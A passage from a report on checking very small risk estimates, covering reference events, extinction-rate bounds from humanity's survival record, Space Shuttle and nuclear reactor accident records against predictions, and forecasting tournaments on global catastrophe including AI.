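| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Straight flush on the first deal | About 1 in 72,000 |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Four of a kind | 1 in 4,165 |
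| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Royal flush on the first deal | 1 in 649,740 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Twenty heads in a row | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Major lottery jackpot on one ticket | Depends on the lottery |
| LL-0 | 1 in a trillion or less | Perpetual motion machine | Impossible |

Four of the seven examples with dice, coins or cards are in the wrong band. The straight flush and four of a kind are each in the other's band. The double sixes are two bands too high, so an assessor who thinks a risk is about as likely as the double sixes would record it as at least 46 times more likely than they believe it is. The numerical ranges are still usable, but the examples are meant for people who find the ranges hard to picture.

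The bands also leave a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. A Powerball jackpot falls in this gap if its score of 8.1 is right. The gap affects the result because Wisakanto and colleagues combine likelihood with severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. An event that kills at least 500 million people gets a 6 at LL-1 and a 0 at LL-0, so an assessor who puts its probability at 1 in a billion has to choose between those two levels.

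The examples also use different units, such as a roll, a game or a year, whereas assessors estimate the chance of harm over a fixed period, such as one year or five. At 62 outbreaks per million years, the laboratory's outbreak risk is in LL-4 over one year and LL-5 over five.

### Asteroids and eruptions

Astronomers and geologists provide reference points for events that nobody has lived through. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects several. Asteroids at least 1 kilometre across hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, which is a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Those at least 5 kilometres across hit about once in 6 million years, or about 1 in 60,000 per century.

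These are frequencies of impacts, not of human extinction. According to *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Some researchers think a 1-kilometre asteroid would not even cause a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen only about once every 15 million years.

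Reference points can be badly wrong too. For volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list an older estimate of once every 1.1 million years and a newer one of once every 17,000 years. Anyone who had used the older figure as a reference point would have had to revise it by a factor of about 65.

### A limit from 200,000 years of survival

Adding up the risks from known hazards leaves out unknown ones, a problem called scenario uncertainty. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoided this by using how long humans have already survived, which reflects all natural hazards together.

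They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). They then asked which rates would make humanity's record very unlikely. Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. If the chance of surviving that long is to be 10%, μ must be ln(10)/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. If it is to be one in a million, μ must be ln(1,000,000)/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000. Higher rates make the record more surprising still. Longer records give lower limits:

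| Record | Length in years | Limit at 10% | Limit at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

All of these are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. The last row is less reliable than the others because several species in the genus, including *Homo erectus*, died out during those 2 million years. Fossil estimates of the mammal extinction rate go up to 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is well below the limits in the first two rows but above 1 in 870,000.

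Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked the limits against the frequencies of individual hazards. A rate of one eruption in 17,000 years is slightly below their most cautious limit of 1 in 14,000, although they say it would exceed it. The rate does exceed their other limits for *Homo sapiens*. But eruptions of this size need not threaten the species. People in South Africa continued to thrive after the most severe one of the past 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago.

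### The survivorship objection

The selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described for planets could also distort humanity's survival record. If people always need 200,000 years to develop science, everyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived at least that long, however dangerous the world is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection by adding a second random event, "observerhood", which a species has to reach before it goes extinct. If observerhood has a constant chance of arriving each year, the bias is small. Even if observerhood would normally take billions of years, the limit at one in a million rises by a factor of only 1.2 and the limit at 10% by a factor of less than 2. This is because when extinction comes quickly, the few species that reach observerhood must have got there unusually fast. If extinction typically takes 1,000 years and observerhood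 a million, those few observers will usually look back on a record of about 1,000 years rather than 200,000.

The objection holds if observers take a fixed time τ to emerge. The probability of the observed record is then e^(−μ(*t*−τ)), so if τ is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years count as evidence. The effect is similar if observers can emerge only after a long series of improbable steps, because early observers are then almost impossible.

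Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found it implausible that language, writing and science could arrive only after a fixed time. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). They argued that anyone who accepts that humanity was this lucky should also accept some small chance that these developments could have come early. They pointed out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

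The archaeological evidence is useful because it shows that timing varied. The other part of the reply depends on how improbable very early science was, which is another tiny probability that nobody can check. The extinction rates of other mammals are better support, because people's existence depends much less on whether those mammals survived.

The limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. A natural disease, for example, might spread much further today because people travel by air. But someone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 is still claiming that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the strictest limit is right.

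For nuclear weapons, the limits provide only a comparison. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combined John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even" with an assumption that 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk for 1962 more than four times their most cautious limit. The result depends on a president's impression and an assumed fraction, so it has much weaker support than the limit.

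### How the question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which organises tournaments on global catastrophe, surveyed 912 college graduates about the same risks. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. FRI then asked the same people again, this time showing them about ten reference events and having them answer in the form "1 in X". The events included a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

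The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, drops of 750,000-fold and 600,000-fold. AI's median was 40% of the median for any cause in the first survey and 50% in the second. Relative judgements were much steadier than absolute ones, as with the teams at the ammonia plant.

The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so their effects can't be separated. In three experiments on rare hazards, people's answers depended strongly on whether the format was "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and showing them a risk ladder or comparison risks did not weaken the effect. One possible reason is that "x in 100,000" allows nothing between zero and 1 in 100,000 unless people write a decimal.

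The examples probably mattered as well. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, a researcher at the institute, described a follow-up that left out the reference events with the lowest probabilities. Several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was as low as it could be, in which case whoever wrote the list determined the number they gave.

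In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) studied a related problem, in which people judge an outcome less likely after seeing the small probability of each pathway to it, even though those probabilities add up. They reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. Such a group can't fully explain FRI's result, because a few extreme answers barely move a median. But the effect is a reason for caution about showing experts an event tree full of small probabilities and then asking them for the total.

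Neither set of survey answers is reliable, but natural extinction rates give some reason to think the second was too low. The lowest estimate of mammal extinction rates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, 0.023 per million species-years, implies a chance of about 1 in 600,000 over 75 years. The survey answer of 1 in 15 million is 25 times lower, even though it also covers risks from weapons and technology. It could be right if humans are far harder to wipe out than other mammals, which is possible because they live in so many places. The first answer, 5%, would have to come almost entirely from human-made risks, for which there is no comparable record.

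FRI had not yet tried the second format on experts or on superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). The format may sway these groups less, since they have more practice with probabilities or firmer views on the subject. But even if it moved experts only a thousandth as far as it moved the public, their estimates would still fall several hundredfold.

### Testing the formats themselves

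Researchers can find out which format works best by testing formats on rare events with known frequencies. Karger demonstrated this on his interviewer, who first put the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting below 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000.

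One person's answer proves little, but it shows how a reference event can help. The interviewer knew enough about stings and lightning to rank them, and the reference let her turn that ranking into a number. If someone has no idea whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than death by lightning, the reference only anchors their estimate.

Larger tests follow the same principle. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013) tested two rating scales, a visual scale and two numerical formats on events with known objective probabilities. Pavel Atanasov, who works with FRI, is leading a larger experiment on low and mid-range probabilities. After a few hundred participants, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether the difference would last.

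A 2023 post that FRI wrote with Avital Morris describes two further tests. One checks whether forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities. For example, someone who gives one laboratory a 1 in a million chance of an outbreak next year should give about a 1 in 1,000 chance of at least one outbreak among a thousand similar, independent laboratories. The other uses simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probabilities. A forecaster can pass the first test and still be wrong by a factor of 100 throughout.

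The post also explains why precision matters for very small probabilities. If forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would treat every forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%, which is a thousand times higher. People asked to think about a tiny chance also tend to exaggerate it, although they often ignore such chances in everyday life.

### When a reference event is comparable

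Any event of known frequency can help people grasp how small a probability is, as a royal flush does for 1 in 650,000. But a reference event is evidence about an unknown risk only if the two share causes, as past laboratory infections do with future ones.

A reference point has to be in the same units as the risk it is compared with. The lightning figure in FRI's survey is one person's chance over a lifetime, whereas extinction by 2100 is a single outcome for everybody. One person's chance of being killed by lightning is small, even though someone is almost certain to be killed by it this year. The figures also depend on how the event is defined. Wisakanto and colleagues put the chance of being struck by lightning within a year at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, while *The Improbability Scale* gives a lightning strike a score of 5.4, which means about 1 in 250,000, at least four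 times as likely.

Karger suggests testing forecasters on questions that move away from known frequencies in steps. Last year's lightning deaths are a good guide to this year's, but a weaker guide to a random person's chance of dying by lightning in 50 years, because technology may change that chance. If forecasters do well on such intermediate questions, there is more reason to trust them on questions slightly further from known frequencies, although the step to an event with no past cases is still large.

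An organiser who uses a ladder can measure how much it anchors the experts by giving half of them a ladder that ends at 1 in 10,000 and the other half one that ends at 1 in 100 million. If everyone sees the same ladder, their answers may agree only because they chose the same rung. If the two groups' medians differ by a factor of 100, the range around the final estimate should span at least that factor.

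## Predicted accident rates compared with actual accidents

The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors have enough operating history to compare some small predicted probabilities with actual accidents. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews. The world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by 2012, and counts of core melts in that time range from three to eight.

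### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up during launch in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely such a loss was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported answers ranging from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

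Formal estimates varied almost as much. The table takes most of them from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, and adds the chance of losing at least two Shuttles in 135 flights if the estimate had been right for every flight:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of at least two losses |
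|---|---|---|
| NASA management, before 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.009% to 0.8% |
| SERA Inc., 1983 | 1 in 35 | 90% |
| NASA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 28% |
| NASA, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 11% |
| NASA, 2009 | 1 in 85 | 47% |

Two losses in 135 flights rule out the managers' figure and make 1 in 1,000 very doubtful, but they can't distinguish among the other four figures. The 95% confidence interval for the loss rate runs from 1 in 19 to about 1 in 560.

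The 2009 figure comes from *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues. They gave a range of 1 in 123 to 1 in 59 and said it agreed closely with the flight history, which was then two losses in 129 flights. This comparison is a weak test because the analysts already knew about both accidents. They were also estimating the risk of the improved 2009 vehicle, while the flight history includes the much more dangerous early flights.

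*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimates how dangerous those flights were by applying NASA's latest model, which included everything learned in 30 years, to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) summarises a Florida Today report that gives the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next sixteen and 1 in 90 by the end. Benjamin and colleagues show 1 in 12 for the first flight.

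If the newspaper's figures are right, NASA had only a 7% chance of reaching the 25th flight, *Challenger*'s last, without losing a Shuttle. NASA may have been lucky, or hindsight may have made the recalculated risks too high. The flight record can't show which, because one loss in 25 flights is consistent with any loss rate from about 1 in 5 to 1 in 990.

### Which errors sank the Shuttle estimates

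Engineers knew about both fatal hazards before the accidents. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints on flights before *Challenger*, and foam from the fuel tank had hit the orbiter before a piece of it fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. Benjamin and colleagues therefore call the hazards underappreciated rather than unknown. In this report's terms, the scenarios had been identified but assigned the wrong probabilities.

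Part of the error was in the failure rate of solid-fuel rockets, which NASA could have looked up. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, that careful selection and inspection might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that one study for NASA found a failure rate of about 1 in 40, and that the agency used "engineering judgment" to replace it with 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Over the whole program, the Shuttle used 270 boosters, two per flight, and one failed.

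The models were also poor. NASA predicted O-ring erosion by fitting a curve to scattered data, with some points twice as high as the curve and some half as high. Officials were also reassured by a "safety factor of three", because the worst erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. For *Columbia*, the model of foam damage had not been adequately tested over the full range of flight conditions.

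NASA's 1995 assessment also omitted some scenarios, but they didn't cause either accident. It covered launch and landing, the propulsion and three of the orbiter's systems. In the 2009 assessment, 45% of the risk came from events that begin in orbit, mainly strikes by tiny meteoroids and debris. No Shuttle was lost that way, so the flight record can't confirm that figure or show that the omission was harmless. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding attribute much of the optimism in past Shuttle studies to a different omission, that of human causes such as poor testing and unchecked software.

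The Shuttle also changed. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a federal directive, more debris hit the orbiter, and the recalculated risk rose by about 80%. An estimate that was accurate before the change would have been too low after it.

Benjamin and colleagues tried to work out what a careful analyst could have known at the time. They replaced the high probabilities for booster failure and foam strikes, learned from the accidents, with the lower present-day ones. On this basis, the actual risk just before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, the PRA would have given about 1 in 50. The remaining factor of 2,000 between 1 in 50 and the managers' 1 in 100,000 had little to do with the limits of risk analysis.

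### Adding a margin for new systems

Other rockets have also failed more often in their early launches. Among 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998, 28% of each system's first five launches failed on average, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. This is better evidence than the Shuttle's record alone because the 19 systems include some that worked well from the start.

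Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in the first version of their paper, proposed adding a margin to the calculated risk of any new system. The margin is a multiple of the risk from known causes:

| Type of system | Margin to add |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or other cycles of operation, with the risk now steady | 0 |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety first | About 1 times |
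| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 times |
| New technology, extreme time pressure, safety well below cost or schedule | Up to 9 times |

For the hypothetical laboratory, a margin of 4 would raise the original tree's mean from 2 to about 10 outbreaks per million years, which is at the limit. The margin would not cover the infected worker, because including that worker raised the mean about thirtyfold.

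The margins are based on experience, but very little of it. The factor of 4 comes mainly from the Shuttle, so it depends on NASA's retrospective model. It is also uncertain when the risk falls. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve on which the risk halves about every 40 flights, whereas Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly improved over its first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mainly after accidents. Continued flying alone may therefore not reduce the risk as expected.

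### Counting core melts

The Reactor Safety Study's best estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years predicts 0.74 core melts in the 14,766 reactor-years of operation up to the end of 2011. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four, or one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. The Reactor Safety Study's best estimate is outside that interval, but its upper bound of 1 in 4,000 is inside.

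Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight in 15,247 reactor-years. The last column below gives the chance of at least as many core melts as each count includes, if they happen independently at 1 in 20,000:

| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
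| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 0.7% |
| Raju, Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.014% |
| Raju, Fukushima as three accidents | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.00014% |
| United States only | 1 | 3,731 | 1 in 3,700 | 17% |

The three worldwide lists share only Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). Rose and Sweeting add a 1967 accident at a British reactor in Dumfries. Raju leaves it out but includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Nobody can check the lists against an official one. Member states report incidents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the agency keeps the reports public for only 12 months.

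Much of the remaining difference comes from Fukushima, where three reactors melted down after one tsunami. Raju counts three accidents because each reactor contributes its own operating years to the total, while Rose and Sweeting count one because the three had a common cause. Raju's count works for estimating the average chance that a particular reactor melts down. The last column assumes that accidents are independent, so Fukushima should count once there.

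Pooling different reactor designs affects the comparison even more. The Reactor Safety Study covered American plants, whereas Chernobyl's design was built only in the Soviet Union. American plants had one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of a core melt in that time would be 17%. The record doesn't refute the study's estimate or do much to confirm it, since one core melt in that time is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 147,000 reactor-years.

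### Are newer reactors safer?

Raju's main target was a set of much lower estimates. Areva and Westinghouse put the core-damage frequency of their new designs at 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, and India's nuclear operator gave 10⁻⁷ for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju began by treating every rate as equally likely and updated on the accidents with Bayes' theorem. If *n* accidents have occurred in T reactor-years, and λT is small, the probability that the true rate is no higher than λ is then roughly:

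(λT)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

With λ at 10⁻⁷, λT is 0.0015. Even with the lower count of six accidents, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

That number is tiny because it is easy to rule out an average rate of 10⁻⁷ for the world's past reactors. None of the reactors that melted down was of the three new designs. Raju repeated the calculation with safety standards that improve exponentially over time or differ between regions, and reports that the conclusion still held. This addresses the objection that safety has improved steadily across the industry well, but it is a weaker reply to the claim that one new design is a thousand times safer than its predecessors, because such a design has hardly any record of its own.

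Some other PRAs also agree better with the record. The estimates that Rose and Sweeting collected for particular American and German plants ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The highest is about 1 in 2,900, slightly above the rate implied by their own count of accidents. Raju's results are therefore evidence against very low estimates rather than against every use of PRA.

Core melts are too few to show whether safety improved with experience, so Rose and Sweeting looked for signs of learning in lists of all known incidents. They found no significant improvement in 16 incidents from a list in the *Guardian* newspaper. In a larger list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the yearly incident rate per reactor fell from 1 in 100 in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010, while total operating experience grew about 150-fold. But the data are patchy. American reactors had over three times as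 many listed incidents per reactor-year as reactors elsewhere, possibly because they were less safe or because Americans reported more incidents.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, compiled 216 events and measured their severity by cost in dollars. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, they found a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, with 388 reactors running. That is one such accident per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years, roughly ten to twenty times rarer than Rose and Sweeting's core melts. Both results can be right, because a core melt may cost far less than Fukushima did. Wheatley and colleagues also found that accidents were becoming less frequent but more severe. Their longer paper, *Of disasters and dragon kings*, describes a separate class of runaway disasters, so extrapolating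 from small incidents would underestimate the largest ones.

*Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) estimates a 14% chance of a worst-category accident somewhere in the world over five years, which implies a 50% chance over about 23 years. Even a severity scale leaves room for disagreement, and the paper warns that the definition of a nuclear accident is fuzzy.

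It will take many years of reactor operation to show whether the predicted accident rates are right. In an earlier article, Rose and Sweeting (2016) warned that more than one core melt could occur within the next decade. At their rate, 443 reactors would have an expected 1.2 core melts in that decade, with a 30% chance of none.

### Known hazards, missing scenarios and the tsunami

Benjamin and colleagues attribute two of the three core melts they count to scenarios that analysts had left out. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked the instruments to diagnose the problem, a factor missing from the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for the loss of emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions that existing analyses did not cover. They attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. Known risks therefore caused one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's estimate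 of 1 in 20,000. On this reading, the study's estimates were reasonable for the risks it included, but it left out too many others.

The argument is attractive, but it depends on classifying three accidents after the fact, and Fukushima is the hardest to classify. Tsunamis were a known hazard, but one this large was not expected because the accepted relationship for that coast ruled out an earthquake near magnitude 9. The accident was therefore at least partly the result of a model error.

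The tsunami also disabled 12 of Fukushima's 13 emergency diesel generators at once. Raju supposes that each generator has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year. Under the usual assumption that backups fail independently, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. Better data on individual generators would have made that estimate more precise but no less wrong, because it would still have assumed independent failures.

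### Near misses as partial evidence

Feynman thought NASA should have learned from near misses, which are more common than accidents. He argued that if the true risk of a flight is not tiny, a reasonable number of flights will show troubles and near failures. The Shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds, or about 500 engine-flights, would bring at least one more surprise, and concluded that the chance of losing a mission to the engines was at least 1 in 500. NASA management had claimed 1 in 100,000. The 2009 assessment estimated the chance of catastrophic engine failure at 1 in 652.

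The NRC has analysed near misses since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Analysts enter an event, such as a failed pump during a power cut, into the plant's PRA. They treat the equipment that failed as failed and give the equipment that worked its usual chance of failing. The result is the probability that the event would have led to core damage. An event at or above 1 in a million counts as a precursor, and one at or above 1 in 1,000 as a significant precursor. The probability was about 6 in 1,000 for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where inspectors found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid.

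Suppose that a group of laboratories like the hypothetical one has ten broken containers in 1,000 laboratory-years. The event tree gives each break a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an outbreak, so the estimated rate is 1 outbreak per million laboratory-years. If the virus escaped in one of the ten cases but did not spread, that case would count as a 1 in 100 chance instead, and the estimate would rise to about 11 per million. The staff would then have a reason to re-examine the barrier even though no outbreak had occurred.

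The reason is not overwhelming, because even with a sound barrier there is a 10% chance of at least one escape in ten breaks. Adding up precursors also counts some risk twice. The sum includes the risk from a possible escape each time a container breaks, then counts that risk again if an escape happens. Even if the event tree is exactly right, the total will average almost double the true outbreak rate. Precursor scores are therefore safer for ranking events and watching trends than for estimating absolute risk.

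Near-miss scores based on a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) also have the PRA's gaps, since an event that the model cannot represent gets no score. But a person reading the incident reports can still notice such an event. If a laboratory worker was found to be infected but had happened to spend the week at home alone, a reader could identify the pathway missing from the event tree. NASA had a similar opportunity when it found O-ring erosion on shuttle flights, but officials treated each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reassurance about the next.

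### Error bars in physics

Physicists' uncertainty estimates can be checked without waiting for a disaster, because later, more precise experiments show how far off earlier values were. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared past measurements and recommended values with later ones and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is 299,792, so his error was four times the stated uncertainty.

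These scientists were careful, and what they were measuring does not change. They could estimate random scatter by repeating a measurement, but repetition does not reveal a fault in the apparatus or the theory behind it. Risk analysis has the same problem when a long record of filter tests comes from a test that measures the wrong thing.

Alexander Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, proposed using past errors to correct stated uncertainties. An analyst collects old estimates in a field, divides each error by the uncertainty stated at the time, and counts how often errors of each size occurred. Large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and their frequency falls roughly exponentially with size. The analyst then widens the error bars on new estimates to account for these large errors.

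For illustration, suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* stated standard deviations is e^(−*x*). The chance of an error larger than five standard deviations is then about 1 in 150, compared with 1 in 1.7 million under a bell curve. For the laboratory's chance of spread, five standard deviations is a factor of 28, but the error factor grows only from 3 to 4.7. Applying the same correction to all three steps raises the mean from 2 to about 5 outbreaks per million years, because the mean is sensitive to rare, large errors.

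This method corrects for errors that nobody suspected, but it requires a relevant record of past errors. Past errors in measuring the speed of light are weak evidence of how wrong virologists are about a new virus, and a field where the true answers never became known has no such record. An analyst could use the record of a similar field, such as forecasts of past epidemics, but would then have to argue that the two are similar enough.

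### What a track record can and cannot settle

A few accidents can show that a risk estimate is far too low, as the loss of two Shuttles did for the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight. Confirming an estimate that low would take an impractically long period of safe operation. The Shuttle flew safely 24 times before the *Challenger* accident. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79% if the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000, so those flights gave hardly any reason to prefer the managers' estimate.

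Estimates of risk can also be too high. According to Jones, a NASA analysis during the Apollo programme gave a less than 5% chance of success, and the agency's head stopped such work for fear that the numbers would do "irreparable harm". Astronauts then landed on the Moon on six of seven attempts, and all of them came home. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes would have been about 1 in 10 million. Jones attributes much of Apollo's care over safety to the early awareness of danger. The estimate may therefore have helped to reduce the risk, and comparing an estimate with the outcome is a reliable test only if nobody acted on the estimate.

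Famous failures are also a biased sample. If 100 space programmes each correctly estimated their risk of losing a vehicle at 1 in 1,000 per flight and flew 135 times, on average about one of them would lose two or more vehicles through bad luck. Investigators would study that programme, find a loss rate about 15 times the estimate, and probably find engineers whose warnings managers had ignored, since most large programmes have such engineers. Jones sees this sort of hindsight bias in both Shuttle inquiries.

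Bad luck can't explain two losses if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, because only about one in a million such programmes would then have two. But it could explain much of a fivefold or tenfold gap between predicted and actual rates. To measure how far PRAs usually err, researchers would have to collect the estimates before the outcomes are known and include the plants and rockets that never had a newsworthy accident.

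## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on global catastrophe

Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes, so hindsight can't influence the estimates. The largest one on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organised it and recruited 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the others specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Some of the 172 questions had answers by 2025, but the most important ones are about what will happen by 2100.

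### Four rounds of forecasts

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages:

1. Participants made their own forecasts.
2. They discussed the questions in online groups, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their forecasts.
3. Each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts. They debated again and could revise again.
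4. The merged groups saw one another's forecasts and arguments, and everyone could make a final revision.

As in the IDEA protocol, participants did not have to agree. They typically spent dozens of hours on the task. FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. It can't reward accuracy on questions about 2100, so it also rewarded participants for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting each other's forecasts.

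The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), Clancy, and Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
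| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% | 5.7 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |

FRI reported that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups' extinction forecasts is almost the same for both risks. The ratio can be much larger for biology. Clancy converted the forecasts into yearly risks from advanced biotechnology and found that the experts' extinction risk was 140 times the superforecasters'. This difference affected his conclusion about whether society should speed up science. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that it should not if the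 long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more.

The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens (0.01% for pathogens) add up to about 0.46%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. Part of the difference may be an allowance for unlisted causes, like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. It may also be an artefact of using medians, which don't add up the way one person's probabilities should.

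### Why months of argument changed so little

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published paper on the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite rewards for persuasion. It says this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they run little risk of an embarrassing result. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits this explanation.

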